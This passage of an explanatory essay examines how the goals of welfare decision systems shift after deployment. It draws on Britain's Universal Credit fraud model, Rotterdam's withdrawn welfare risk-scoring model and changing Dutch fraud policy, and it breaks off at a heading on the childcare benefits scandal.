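# How the Objectives of Welfare Decision Systems Change After Deployment

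## Welfare decision systems and the places where their goals are set

A welfare decision system is the combination of software, rules and staff that a public agency uses to decide who receives a benefit, whose claim to check and whom to offer extra help. Some of the software follows fixed rules that officials wrote, and some uses machine-learning models, which find statistical patterns in past cases and use them to score new ones. Agencies use these systems largely because of volume. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, spent £311.2 billion on benefits and State Pension in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026).

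Welfare administration has two functions, support (getting help to people) and control (checking and sanctioning them). Most systems do some of both, and the balance can shift long after launch. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of American state and county systems, describes welfare algorithms as moving between support and control. To follow such a shift, we need to know where in the system people set its goals, and a single benefit claim can illustrate most of these places.

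### One claim, from application to review

Maria Kovacs is an invented claimant, but she goes through the procedure DWP actually uses for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people. She is 52, a Hungarian citizen and a self-employed cleaner. After losing several clients, she applies for Universal Credit and asks for an advance because she can't wait for the first payment.

Her request passes through a machine-learning classifier that assesses the risk of such requests before payment, according to DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes the steps. The model, which DWP trained on historical claims, gives the request a score for the probability of fraud or error. If the score is above a threshold, DWP pauses the payment and sends the request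 to a caseworker. The caseworker does not see the score and does not know whether the model produced the referral, because DWP mixes in requests from a control group. Maria finds the extra evidence, the caseworker approves the advance, and the money comes slightly late; the median delay is one day. She was a false positive, a correctly paid claimant whom the system selected as suspect. DWP then adds the outcome of the review to the data it uses to update the model.

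Maria's monthly payments begin. When she writes to her case manager through her online account, a different machine-learning model estimates whether her message may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer urgent messages sooner. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* documents this tool, which is used to support people on the same benefit.

Two years later her claim comes up for Targeted Case Review, a programme that DWP began in 2022 to find and correct wrong payments in existing claims. Simple rules select claims by flagging activity or circumstances that DWP associates with error, and DWP adds some claims at random. An agent asks Maria for evidence. She has two weeks to supply it, and DWP may suspend her payments if she does not. After a telephone interview, the agent closes the review, arranges to correct an underpayment or overpayment, or, if they suspect fraud, passes the file to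 investigators.

### Six levels

People set goals for this chain of events at six levels.

| Level | Who usually sets it | What it settles for Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament | What she is entitled to, and which powers DWP has to check |
| Ministerial priority | Ministers and the Treasury | Whether speed or checking gets money and attention |
| Performance target | The agency's leadership | Which results count as success |
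| Target variable | Policy staff and data scientists | Which outcome the model predicts about her request |
| Threshold and review capacity | Operational managers | Whether her case reaches a reviewer |
| Caseworker's action | Front-line staff | What happens to her after selection |

A change at one level does not necessarily change the others. The law requires DWP to pay people on time and in full, and overpayments and underpayments both depart from what Parliament intended. Parliament can add to the law without changing that duty. For example, the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill, which the government introduced in January 2025, contained a power to compel banks to supply information about eligibility. Such a power expands checking but does not change Maria's entitlement, the advances model or the model's threshold.

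A department's priorities can reverse while its duty to pay correctly stays the same. During the COVID-19 pandemic, DWP suspended some controls to pay a surge of new Universal Credit claimants quickly. It later restored them, and the government has awarded £6.7 billion of dedicated funding for work on fraud and error over the nine years to 2028-29. This funding was expected to lower benefit spending, and the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster, built the expected reduction into its projections. Funding decisions can affect claimants without anyone changing a model. Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the previous week's Budget had funded another year of Targeted Case Review and a wider extension to Pension Credit, a benefit for older people.

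DWP judges its work on fraud and error mainly by estimated savings in benefit spending. In December 2021 it expected Targeted Case Review to save £2 billion by 2026-27; by late 2025 it expected £13.6 billion by March 2030. Part of the rise comes from the later end date and the larger workforce. DWP first aimed to return the overpayment rate across welfare to its pre-pandemic level, 3.1% on DWP's chosen measure. By July 2026 it was aiming for 2.8% by 2028-29. MPs have asked for a more ambitious target and DWP has refused, as Civil Service World's *DWP rejects call for ‘more ambitious’ fraud and error reduction target* reported.

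What counts towards a measure can also change. In 2023-24 DWP removed underpayments caused by claimants' own mistakes from its fraud and error statistics and renamed them "Unfulfilled Eligibility", a category worth £3.7 billion in 2025-26. The National Audit Office accepts the legal argument that claimants have no right to the higher amount until they supply the correct information, but it still reports the category because it bears on how well the benefit system performs overall. If Maria understates her earnings by £100, the resulting overpayment counts as fraud or error, but if she overstates them by £100, the underpayment does not.

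The target variable is the measurable outcome that a model predicts as a stand-in for the declared aim. The advances model predicts fraud or error in a request, and its labels, the recorded values for past cases, come from the findings of earlier reviews. The journal model predicts risk of harm. Both models operate within Universal Credit, under the same department. If DWP trained a model to find claimants who receive less than they are eligible for, Maria might again be selected for review, this time to her advantage, without Parliament having to change the law.

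A threshold has little effect without staff to review claims. Targeted Case Review started in February 2022 with seven agents and averaged about 6,000, including contractors, in 2024-25. Between 2022-23 and 2024-25, the share of reviewed claims that contained an error fell from 32% to 20%. Correctly paid claimants became far more likely to face a review, whatever was in their files. Applying those shares to the number of completed reviews gives roughly 17,000 reviews of correct claims in 2022-23, for which the figures start in August, and roughly 740,000 in 2024-25.

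Front-line practice is the last level, and it can change how claimants experience being selected for review even when the selection rules stay the same. DWP introduced "warm-up calls", in which agents who are concerned about a claimant's welfare or ability to understand the process telephone the claimant before asking for evidence. Agents can also pause a review, for example when a claimant is in hospital.

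### Declared aim, specification and objective

Arguments about what a welfare system is for often conflate its declared aim, its specification and its objective. The *declared aim* is the purpose stated in law or by the agency. The *specification* is the written statement of what the system must do, including its target variable, thresholds and constraints. The *objective* is the goal the system serves in practice, given its model, its rules and the way staff use it. Observers infer the objective from whom the system selects, what then happens to those people and which results managers reward.

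One of DWP's published goals shows how much a goal can differ from its measures. The goal is to deliver efficient services that treat people with dignity and respect. The National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions Overview 2024 25* (2025) lists two measures for it, the monetary value of fraud and error and overall customer satisfaction. The first gives some indication of efficiency, but dignity is measured only through overall satisfaction.

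The closest parallel in the machine-learning literature is in Rudner and Toner (2021). *Key Concepts in AI Safety* separates the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy the designer builds in) and the revealed specification (how the system behaves once deployed). Its example is a robot that should move a mug without breaking anything. The designer writes a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness, and the robot's behaviour then exposes whatever the formula left out. The parallel with welfare is imperfect because Rudner and Toner assume a designer whose wishes are settled, whereas Parliament, ministers and managers all have a say in what a benefit system should do, and they change their minds. The revealed specification also covers only the machine-learning system, while the objective of a welfare system includes what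 caseworkers do with its output.

If a system's declared aim and its objective differ on the first day of operation, the specification is at fault. *Objective change*, by contrast, is a difference in the same running system's objective between two dates, so establishing it takes evidence from both.

### Deliberate change and drift

Some changes to a system's objectives are deliberate. When DWP suspended controls during the pandemic, it chose speed over checking and could explain why. *Objective drift* is a change in objectives that happens without an explicit decision. It is broader than concept drift, the statistical term for a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts.

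Suppose caseworkers under time pressure begin to record fraud whenever a cleaner cannot produce receipts. Their findings return to the training data, the updated model scores cleaners higher, and more cleaners go to review, although nobody decided to pursue them. This example is hypothetical, but the feedback from findings to training data is part of DWP's documented procedure.

Real cases can be hard to classify. In 2023-24 DWP changed how it estimates savings, revising its assumptions about how much of an overpayment it will recover, how long the error would otherwise have lasted, and what indirect effects its interventions have. As a result, overpayments that staff detected from 2024-25 onwards counted for more in savings than those detected earlier. This was a deliberate decision about estimation. If managers then directed more effort towards the work that now counted for more, the objective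 would have drifted as a side effect. The National Audit Office does not report that this happened.

The distinction between deliberate change and drift matters mostly for accountability. A deliberate change is usually documented and has someone who can defend it, while drift has neither. An agency will probably not notice drift if it keeps no record of who gets selected and with what result.

### Why a model's accuracy is not enough

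A *sociotechnical system* consists of people, organisations, rules and technology that together produce an outcome no single part explains. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander and Axente (2021) write that automated systems and their surroundings change each other over time, often in nonlinear ways. They warn against the "fallacy of the broken part", the instinct to find and repair a faulty component. Drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, they argue that most serious failures trace back to flawed requirements, such as an incomplete description of the task, rather than to coding errors. On this view, an agency could fix every bug in a model and the system could still do the wrong thing.

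Two offices could run the same model with the same threshold, and both could select Maria. In one, a caseworker phones her, checks for underpayment as well as overpayment, and continues her payments during the check. The other stops her payments until she proves her case. The offices would have different objectives even if every measure of the model's accuracy were the same in both.

The advances model shows the same limits in practice. DWP found it about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. A model no better than chance would burden claimants for no benefit. But DWP also found that the model over-referred applicants aged 45 and above and people who are not UK nationals, sending them for review more often than was justified by the fraud caseworkers confirmed among them. Maria belongs to both groups. Of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects,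 DWP had enough data to test only age. In the fairness assessment for its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP concluded that continuing to use the model was reasonable and proportionate after weighing the statistics together with the scale of advances fraud, the safeguards and the effect on payment times. It thereby tacitly accepted that performance figures cannot settle the matter. The model was still in use and still controversial when Trendall (2026) examined its financial return in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

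DWP credits the advances model with saving £4.4 million over the three years to March 2025, about a thousandth of the £4.5 billion it credits to all its counter-fraud work over the same period. A study of the model alone would therefore cover very little of that work, measured by savings.

### Eight dimensions of vulnerability

In *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) list 24 vulnerabilities that can help an analyst look for problems beyond the model. A vulnerability here is a shortcoming in an application or its context that can lead to harm. Dobbe and Wolters found them by searching the literature on machine learning and on system safety, the engineering discipline that treats harm as a product of the whole system. They sorted the vulnerabilities into eight dimensions: misspecification, bias and error, interpretation, performative behaviour, adaptation, dynamic change, downstream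 impact, and accountability.

Several of these can cause harm from the start. A specification may cover the model but omit the work around it, the model may make more errors for some groups, staff may misread or over-trust its output, and nobody may know who is responsible for the result. The other four relate more directly to change over time.

*Dynamic change* covers shifts in the data, in regulation and in an organisation's own priorities. At one bank that Dobbe and Wolters studied, a marketing model gave unusable results after the stock market fell in March 2020, because its training data contained nothing similar. At another, each new version of a model had to pass governance checks, but the IT department could change the model's data sources without any such checks.

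In *adaptation*, the people who use the system work around it or use it in ways its developers did not plan. An interviewee from Amnesty International placed function creep, the gradual extension of a system beyond its original purpose, under adaptation.

*Performative behaviour* means that predictions change the behaviour they predict. Claimants may change what they report once they learn what triggers a review. Staff respond too. An interviewee from the Dutch data protection authority observed that a quota for accepting or rejecting a model's output influences the final decisions.

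*Downstream impact* occurs when one process stores its results and another reuses them. For example, a mistaken fraud marker on Maria's file could affect a later decision by officials who never saw the original evidence.

The list is based on narrow evidence. Dobbe and Wolters interviewed 18 people in late 2021 and early 2022. Eleven were connected with two applications at Dutch banks, one for detecting financial crime and one for email marketing. The other seven came mainly from regulators and civil society organisations. Performative behaviour hardly came up in the two bank cases, and most of the civil society interviewees had not met dynamic change in practice, although the bank staff had. Banks also have no statutory duty to pay their customers a living, and customers can unsubscribe from marketing emails. The eight dimensions are therefore more useful as a list of places to inspect in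 a welfare agency than as evidence of how often things go wrong there. Dobbe and Wolters also left political motives out of their analysis, so their scheme treats statute and ministerial priority, the top two levels in Maria's case, only as outside events to which the people running a model must respond.

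## How a policy aim becomes a prediction target

Benefit law does not specify a variable for a model to predict, so officials and data scientists have to choose one. They then collect past cases labeled for that variable, train a model on them, and decide how many of the highest scores to act on. The policy aim narrows during this process, which is unusually easy to see in the Dutch city of Rotterdam because the city gave journalists the code and trained model behind its welfare risk scores and accidentally released part of the training data.

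### The label

*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the legal duty behind the model. The Dutch Participation Act governs *bijstand*, long-term assistance for people who are able to work but have no job and no remaining unemployment insurance. Municipalities must re-examine recipients periodically, though no more than once every two years, to check that they are still entitled to the benefit. Each municipality may choose its own method. Rotterdam has about 33,000 recipients and agrees the yearly number of re-examinations with its council. If it selected people purely at random, each could expect a re-examination roughly every six years.

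The city's stated aims for these re-examinations are broad. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (2023), a privacy assessment for a planned successor to the model, describes a re-examination mainly as a check on lawful payment, but also as a chance to talk with recipients about their situation and refer them to other services. It lists five goals for the algorithm: efficient spending, effective use of staff, lawful payment, fewer heavy investigations of correctly paid people, and public support for a system in which people get what they are entitled to. The city wrote this list after withdrawing the original model, and it may be tidier than the original aims. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), a draft report on the original project, has "benefit fraud" (*uitkeringsfraude*)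 in its title.

The label was much narrower. Each past case was marked "yes fraud" or "no fraud", according to *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (2023), the technical account by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues of an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The label did not record intent. Recipients must report changes in their household or finances, and someone who hides a salary can get the same "yes" as someone who forgets to mention a new flatmate.

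The prediction target also leaves out underpayment. The city told Braun and colleagues that it wanted to stop people receiving "too much or too little income for too long", yet it judged the model by how often re-examinations ended a benefit or led to a recovery of money. A recipient who was getting too little would presumably count as "no fraud", the same as one who was getting the right amount. People who were entitled to *bijstand* but had never applied could not appear in the data at all. The target reflects the goal of sparing correctly paid people unnecessary scrutiny only indirectly. A more accurate model would send fewer of them to review, but the label does not distinguish a quick look at a bank statement from a home visit.

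Three invented recipients show how much depends on the choice of target.

| Recipient | Likely error per month | Chance of overpayment | Expected overpayment | Expected error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% chance of €20 too much | 60% | €12 | €12 |
| Bram | 20% chance of €300 too much | 20% | €60 | €60 |
| Carla | 50% chance of €150 too little | 0% | €0 | €75 |

A model that predicts the chance of overpayment ranks Anna first. One that predicts the expected amount of overpayment ranks Bram first, and one that counts both overpayments and underpayments ranks Carla first. All three models could be entirely accurate, and an agency could defend any of them as a reading of "pay benefits correctly".

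Black and colleagues found that the American tax authority audited people on low incomes disproportionately, although people on high incomes misreported more. When the researchers changed the prediction target from the probability of misreporting to the amount of income misreported, audits were spread much more evenly across income groups, without any explicit fairness rule. *Bridging the gap*, a review of machine learning in public-sector decisions by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, draws on this study and concludes that choosing a target is often a policy choice, which developers should not make alone. It uses the term *omitted-payoff bias* for the harm that follows when a target captures only some of the objectives that matter.

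People removed from front-line work often choose the prediction target early. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) combines fieldwork at an English social welfare organisation with 22 earlier deployment studies and workshops with practitioners. It finds that targets often reflect managers' priorities, such as long-term savings, while staff need help with more immediate decisions. In child welfare, for instance, caseworkers may worry about a child's safety this week while the tool predicts whether someone will refer the family again over a longer period. Staff then follow the tool selectively, so the objective in practice differs from the specified target.

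### The training set

A model of this kind can learn only from people who have already been investigated. Rotterdam selected those people through random samples, anonymous tips, themed investigations (all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, for example) and, once the model was running, the model's own scores. Buszydlik and colleagues think the expert-driven selection probably explains the bias that journalists later found. About half the people in the training data had a record of some illegality, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients.

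An inflated rate does little harm by itself, because a ranked list depends only on the order of the scores. Mixing selection methods is a more serious problem. In a hypothetical example from Braun and colleagues, anonymous tips uncover more fraud than themed investigations, and women enter the data through tips more often than men do. The model then associates women with fraud even if men and women break the rules equally often. Once such a model helps choose the next cases, the labels from those cases can reinforce the association.

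Some groups hardly appeared in Rotterdam's training data, which included 52 people under 27 when a representative set would have had about 880. Age was still by far the most important variable in the model, and being young raised a person's score.

The city decided to train the successor only on cases that it had selected at random. This deals with the mixture problem but discards data. Gemeente Rotterdam also claims that a model trained this way is "by definition" more effective than random selection, which does not follow. Random selection makes the labels representative, but the city still has to measure whether the model finds a useful pattern in them.

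### From scores to a ranked list

The consultancy Accenture helped Rotterdam build the model, a gradient boosting machine made of 500 decision trees. Each tree is a sequence of up to nine questions about a person that ends in a number. Each new tree corrected the errors of those before it, and the model combined their results into a score between 0 and 1.

The model drew on 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, missed appointments and caseworkers' subjective assessments, some of them about physical appearance. About 20 variables concerned language. None of the variables required the recipient to have done anything suspicious. The score estimated how closely someone resembled people with a "yes" in the file.

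Officials then ranked every recipient by score. Braun and colleagues report that the city referred the top tenth and selected about 1,000 people a year on average. A tenth of the recipients would be about 3,000, so staff capacity or some other filter presumably shortened the list. In 2019 the model accounted for 22% of investigations. SP Rotterdam, the local branch of a party critical of the policy, reports a target of 6,000 re-examinations a year, 22% of which would be about 1,300.

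A ranked list does not show the absolute level of risk. There is always a top tenth, so Rotterdam's list would have been just as long if every recipient had reported everything correctly. The appointments scheduled from the list also included a conversation about extra support, so people received that conversation in order of suspected unlawfulness, regardless of need.

Some of the people selected had to supply documents. Others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to large repayment demands or the end of the benefit. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* states that thousands of high-scoring recipients have been investigated since 2018 and hundreds have lost their benefits.

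The city still had a reasonable argument for the model. With a fixed number of re-examinations, a better hit rate means fewer correctly paid people under review, and finding an error early keeps the debt small. According to the city's internal documents, the model was 50% more accurate than random selection. If this refers to the hit rate, and the 21% figure is right, then about 32 of every 100 people selected had broken a rule and 68 had not, compared with 79 who had not under random selection. But the burden of review no longer fell evenly on all recipients, as it does when selection is random.

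Gemeente Rotterdam says that from 2018 to 2021, re-examinations based on the model ended more benefits and recovered money more often than random or themed ones. But Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the model's performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". Both may be right, because a model can be weak across the whole population and still do somewhat better than chance among the people it ranks highest. However, the city measured only the results of enforcement.

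### The audit, the withdrawal and the 2023 tests

Rotterdam used the model on real recipients for about four years, although it never officially left its pilot stage. In April 2021 the city's independent audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *gekleurde technologie*, a report on the city's algorithms. It found that responsibility for the welfare model was badly organised. Nobody could trace which ethical choices the developers had made, and recipients could not find out what part the model had played in their invitation. The auditors warned that low literacy, which can act as a proxy for other characteristics, might bias the results, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. The city also did not evaluate whether its algorithms performed better than older methods. The city's executive accepted all six recommendations.

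Days later a trade union and a civil rights group, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), asked the council to stop profiling recipients and help them with their administrative duties instead. This would have changed the objective without changing the law. Rotterdam put the model on hold in mid-2021. It told the journalists that it had changed the selection of variables four times but still could not remove the bias.

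According to the Pulitzer Center, Accenture had earlier promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" in a white paper, and an alderman had said there was no bias in the algorithm's input or output. The model's code contained a script to check whether certain groups were over-represented among high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

Lighthouse Reports ran such checks in 2023 on the last version of the model. One measured how often people with a given characteristic scored above the high-risk threshold. Another isolated the effect of the characteristic. For example, the journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, changed nothing else and compared the scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be above the threshold. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as those with good Dutch. Parents were over-represented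 above the threshold by a factor of almost 1.7 in the raw data, but by only 1.09 when the test isolated having one child, so most of the gap came from other characteristics associated with parenthood. Combinations of traits mattered more than single traits, and a profile of a migrant mother crossed the threshold more than five times as often as that of a single Dutch man.

These tests show how the model treated people, but not whether it treated them wrongly. Braun and colleagues did not have the fraud labels, so they could not check whether women with high scores had broken the rules as often as men with the same scores, or whether the model made more mistakes about one group. They also had to use the unrepresentative training data, and some of their hypothetical people had unlikely combinations of traits. Rotterdam nonetheless accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached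 similar conclusions. It began preparing the model's successor in late 2021. According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam spent years working on an unbiased model of its own.

### Five hazards, and what a readable model would have changed

Much of the criticism concerned opacity, so a model that people can understand seems a natural remedy. Buszydlik and colleagues tested this idea with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a system-safety method that traces unacceptable losses back to the control failures that cause them. They mapped who controlled what in Rotterdam's process and identified five types of hazard. For each type, they asked whether explanation tools, which describe an opaque model's reasoning after training, could help even if the tools worked perfectly. They also considered interpretable models, whose logic people can read directly.

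Their list begins with *insufficient data quality*. An outside advisory commission considered several of the 50 most influential variables unsuitable for profiling. Deciding whether a variable is too subjective, or too loosely connected to the aim, takes knowledge of welfare and law. A readable model would let people see the variable, but they would still need that knowledge to decide whether it belongs there.

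*Weak transparency standards* are an organisational failure. Rotterdam did not tell recipients that a model had selected them, and making a model interpretable does not make it more transparent to people who are never told about it. According to the city, the officials who carry out re-examinations also do not know how a person was selected. This keeps the score from influencing their findings, but it also makes it harder for them to recognise a bad selection.

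*Imprecise model feedback* refers to repeated investigations. A finding of "no fraud" should increase trust in a recipient, but someone whose circumstances stay the same will tend to get the same high score next time. The city investigated some people more than once. The remedy is administrative, such as checking the date and result of the last investigation before sending an invitation.

Explanation tools could reasonably reduce the other two hazards. *Erroneous interpretation of outcomes* arises when staff cannot correct a model that they don't understand. *Unreliable handling of complaints* arises when recipients, who depend on the benefit and may be afraid to object, cannot challenge a score. Advice on what would lower the score, such as keeping appointments, might help them. This help is limited because the model uses 315 variables, which form 49,455 possible pairs. When Buszydlik and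 colleagues used one standard method to find what would have to change for a different result, some of the solutions altered up to 70 variables.

By this reasoning, an interpretable model would have left the problems of data quality, transparency and repeated investigation in place. It would have eased the other two problems but not solved them, because most people cannot read even a simple formula with 315 terms. None of the five problems concerns the label itself, so a Rotterdam model with clean data, clear explanations and a fair complaints procedure would still have searched for unlawful payments and overlooked Carla. The analysis is limited because it relies on public documents, the city having declined an interview, and because its hazards are partly hypothetical.

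### Estimating what a review would change

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues first ask what the decision-maker is trying to achieve, which they call *utility*, and then choose the quantity to estimate accordingly. An ordinary risk model estimates what tends to happen to people like the person being assessed, but an agency deciding whether to intervene usually needs to know what difference the intervention would make.

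A high predicted risk does not always mean that intervening will help. Suppose a recipient has just started a job and will report it next week. The risk that this month's payment is wrong is high, but a review would achieve almost nothing. Austria's employment service used a model that sorted job seekers by their risk of long-term unemployment and gave priority to the middle group. People with the same risk can benefit very differently from the same training course, so risk alone may not show who should get it. Reinmund and colleagues observed staff at the English organisation using a risk model's most important variables to work out which services to offer, but the staff found that no service could change those variables.

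*Counterfactual prediction* addresses the gap by estimating outcomes with and without the intervention. Write Y(1) for a person's outcome if the agency intervenes and Y(0) for the outcome if it does not. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both, so the model estimates the average effect for people with the same recorded characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

An intervention's effect is the difference between the expected outcomes with and without it, but an agency sometimes needs to predict only one of the two. If the law obliges an agency to investigate every child at high risk of abuse, however likely the investigation is to succeed, the agency needs only Y(0), the expected outcome if it does nothing. A risk score can also work when it ranks people in the same order as the effect would.

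The estimate depends on assumptions that data cannot confirm, and in Rotterdam they look doubtful. One is that the records include everything that influenced both the selection and the outcome, which is unlikely when a tip or a caseworker's impression prompted the review. Another is that people of every kind had some chance of being reviewed and some chance of being left alone, but 52 people under 27 provide little evidence for a whole age group. The method also assumes that reviewing one person does not affect another, although people who share a household's costs may affect each other's benefits. Finally, it assumes that the intervention comes in a single version, although a document check is very different from a home visit. Benefit control adds a difficulty that job training does not have, because an agency often learns that a payment was wrong only by reviewing it. Y(0) may therefore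 never be recorded for the people it leaves alone.

*Policy learning* goes a step further and learns the selection rule itself, looking for the rule that scores highest on a utility that someone has defined in advance. For the three invented recipients, a simple version would choose the rule π, which equals 1 for people to review and 0 for everyone else, that maximises the average of

π(x) × [a·o(x) + b·u(x) − c]

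Here o(x) is the monthly overpayment that a review would end, u(x) is the monthly underpayment it would end, and c is the cost of the review, including the strain on the person. The weights a and b express how much each kind of correction matters. With both weights at 1 and a cost equivalent to €30 a month, the rule selects Bram and Carla but not Anna. If b is zero instead, it selects only Bram.

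This formula improves on "yes fraud" because it includes underpayment and burden, which the Rotterdam label left out, and anyone can see how much weight each carries. It could also include intent. Unclaimed entitlement would be harder to include, because the agency may have no data on people who never applied.

### Whose utility, and for how long

The formula does not determine who sets a, b and c. In Rotterdam the candidates include the council and the alderman, who had a say in the number of re-examinations, the managers of the welfare department, and the team that selected people for review. Recipients bear most of c but would have no say in it unless one of the others gave them one. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues recognise that stakeholders often struggle to state exact weights, and that critics object to measuring things as different as money and fairness on a single scale. One alternative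 they describe is to show decision-makers the rules under which no goal can improve without another getting worse, and let them pick. This makes the trade-off visible but still requires someone to choose.

The utility also has to stay the same, because policy learning maximises a utility fixed beforehand and the resulting rule is right only for those weights. If a new council stopped caring about underpayments, the old rule would still select Carla until someone trained a new one. If a council began to care about them, a rule trained with b at zero would still not select her. Checks on predictive accuracy would not reveal either mismatch, because the estimates of o(x) and u(x) could still be accurate.

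Changing a system's purpose can change which inputs are acceptable, as well as how they are weighted. In Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), an advisory commission examined the variables that Rotterdam used between 2017 and 2021 and treated the purpose of re-examination as a leading factor in judging them. The commission would allow more profiling if re-examination were based less on suspicion and more on service, so that the city could reach groups in need of help. A variable that is unacceptable for deciding whom to investigate might then be acceptable for finding people who need help.

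## How changing political priorities reach a running system

Politicians can change how a benefit agency uses its software without changing the software or the agency's legal mandate. In the Netherlands, politicians pushed the same agencies towards fraud control in the early 2010s, towards care for claimants by the early 2020s, and recently back towards efficiency. Throughout, the agencies had the same two basic duties: to pay people what the law grants them and to prevent abuse.

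### Demands that conflict

Municipalities and two national agencies, UWV and the Social Insurance Bank (SVB), carry out much of Dutch social security. UWV runs unemployment insurance, among other schemes. In *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe examined both agencies through policy documents and interviews with experts. They found four "double binds", or pairs of legitimate demands that interfere with each other.

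The agencies need algorithms to carry out policy efficiently, but they must also keep them from harming people. They must standardise and automate, while politicians ask them for the "human dimension", meaning attention to the individual claimant. They both serve and police claimants. They should also tailor solutions to each person's circumstances while treating everybody equally.

Suppose a claimant, Farid, reports a new job three weeks late because he was in hospital. The agency could respond in two ways that both fit its mandate. Software that compares payroll data with benefit payments could issue a standard fine the next day. This would cost little, and everyone who is three weeks late would get the same fine. Alternatively, a caseworker could phone him first, hear about the hospital stay and probably drop the fine. That takes half an hour, and it treats Farid differently from the next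 late reporter, who may have had an equally good excuse and never mentioned it.

Which one Farid gets depends partly on things politicians can change quickly, such as budgets and targets. Segeren and colleagues note that the two sides of a double bind are sometimes hard to compare, and that the trade-off shifts with the social and political climate. The agencies have to both serve and enforce, but nobody has fixed how much service is worth how much enforcement. The mandate doesn't fix the weights in the selection formula described earlier either.

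Political pressure also travels down through the organisation. The front-line staff who use the algorithms work under a manager, a director and a board, and the board deals with the ministry. If those at the top focus on efficiency, the agency can end up monitoring only a few performance indicators. Staff are then less likely to notice that a selection rule harms people, even if the model has not changed.

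This evidence is qualitative. Segeren and his co-authors did not measure how either agency weighed the demands in different years. Segeren also did the research as an intern at the Dutch data protection authority, which coordinates the supervision of algorithms, and he now works there.

### Fraud, then care, then efficiency

*Tussen Ambitie en Uitvoering* (van Atteveldt, Roozendaal and colleagues, 2024) examines thirty years of social security to find out where the priorities behind Dutch fraud policy came from. A parliamentary committee investigating that policy set the questions but did not otherwise steer the research. The researchers reviewed the literature and the legislation. They also searched parliamentary documents, national newspapers, public television subtitles and Twitter by keyword, and read part of this material closely.

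Dutch welfare policy began to harden in the 1990s, when governments adopted New Public Management, which brings market-style competition and incentives into public bodies. Ministers disciplined the benefit agencies with targets, performance indicators and financial incentives, and sometimes imposed stricter enforcement even where the agencies thought it counterproductive. Policymakers treated citizens as rational people who understood the rules and would respond to financial incentives. Sanctions became steadily stricter from 1996. Attitudes towards benefit recipients and Dutch people with a migration background also hardened, and did so further with the rise of the politicians Pim Fortuyn and Geert Wilders in the early 2000s.

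The Dutch crackdown on benefit fraud peaked around 2013. *Het verhaal achter notoire uitkeringsfraude* (Panteia, 2016), a report on repeat benefit fraud, records that the lower house of parliament passed a new Fraud Act by a large majority in the summer of 2012. The act took effect on 1 January 2013 and was based on the principle that fraud must not pay. Dutch social security law still let agencies consider how far a person was to blame and waive a fine for urgent reasons. According to van Atteveldt and colleagues, the agencies rarely used this discretion and the courts went along with them, so front-line practice became harsher than the law required.

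In the same year, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported that a gang had helped Bulgarian migrants register briefly at Dutch addresses and claim allowances retroactively. More than 800 people had obtained about €4 million this way since 2007. The lower house insisted on stricter fraud prevention, and in May the government set up a Fraud Management Team of senior officials from the Tax Administration and the finance ministry.

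From 2007 onwards, other reports warned of mounting problems at the Tax Administration and described the citizens who suffered from them. The press gave these reports little or no attention at first because politicians did not follow them up. Van Atteveldt and colleagues argue that journalists look for conflict and concrete abuses, and that for a long time hardly anyone in politics questioned strict enforcement. This uneven attention to warnings is one reason to suspect that objectives tend to drift towards control.

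Attention shifted to recipients in 2017, and much more from 2019, when the childcare benefits scandal became a national issue. By the early 2020s, Segeren and colleagues write, the emphasis was on carefulness and service. The government opened a public register of algorithms and gave the data protection authority its coordinating role. Van Atteveldt and colleagues are more cautious about how far the change went. They found plans for more tailored decisions, but no clear general softening towards recipients or people with a migration background.

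The evidence is weakest for the most recent change in priorities. Segeren and colleagues report that efficiency is becoming a priority again, with arguments about AI innovation, labour productivity and staff shortages, but they give no figures. In 2012, by contrast, politicians wanted to lose less money to fraud. An agency that automates because it cannot hire enough people might start with letters and payments and leave fraud checks unchanged. It might also do without the caseworker who would have phoned Farid.

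The Dutch record establishes that political language, legislation and enforcement hardened together, but not that one caused another. Van Atteveldt and colleagues consider it "not unlikely" that the climate after the Bulgarian affair contributed to harsh treatment at the Tax Administration. One member of parliament went further in the debate of 23 April 2024 on the committee's findings, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Rapport van de parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening* (2024), saying that MPs had helped to drive the hardening of fraud policy. The speaker added, as the committee had, that this concerned individual members and not the house as a whole.

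### The childcare benefits scandal

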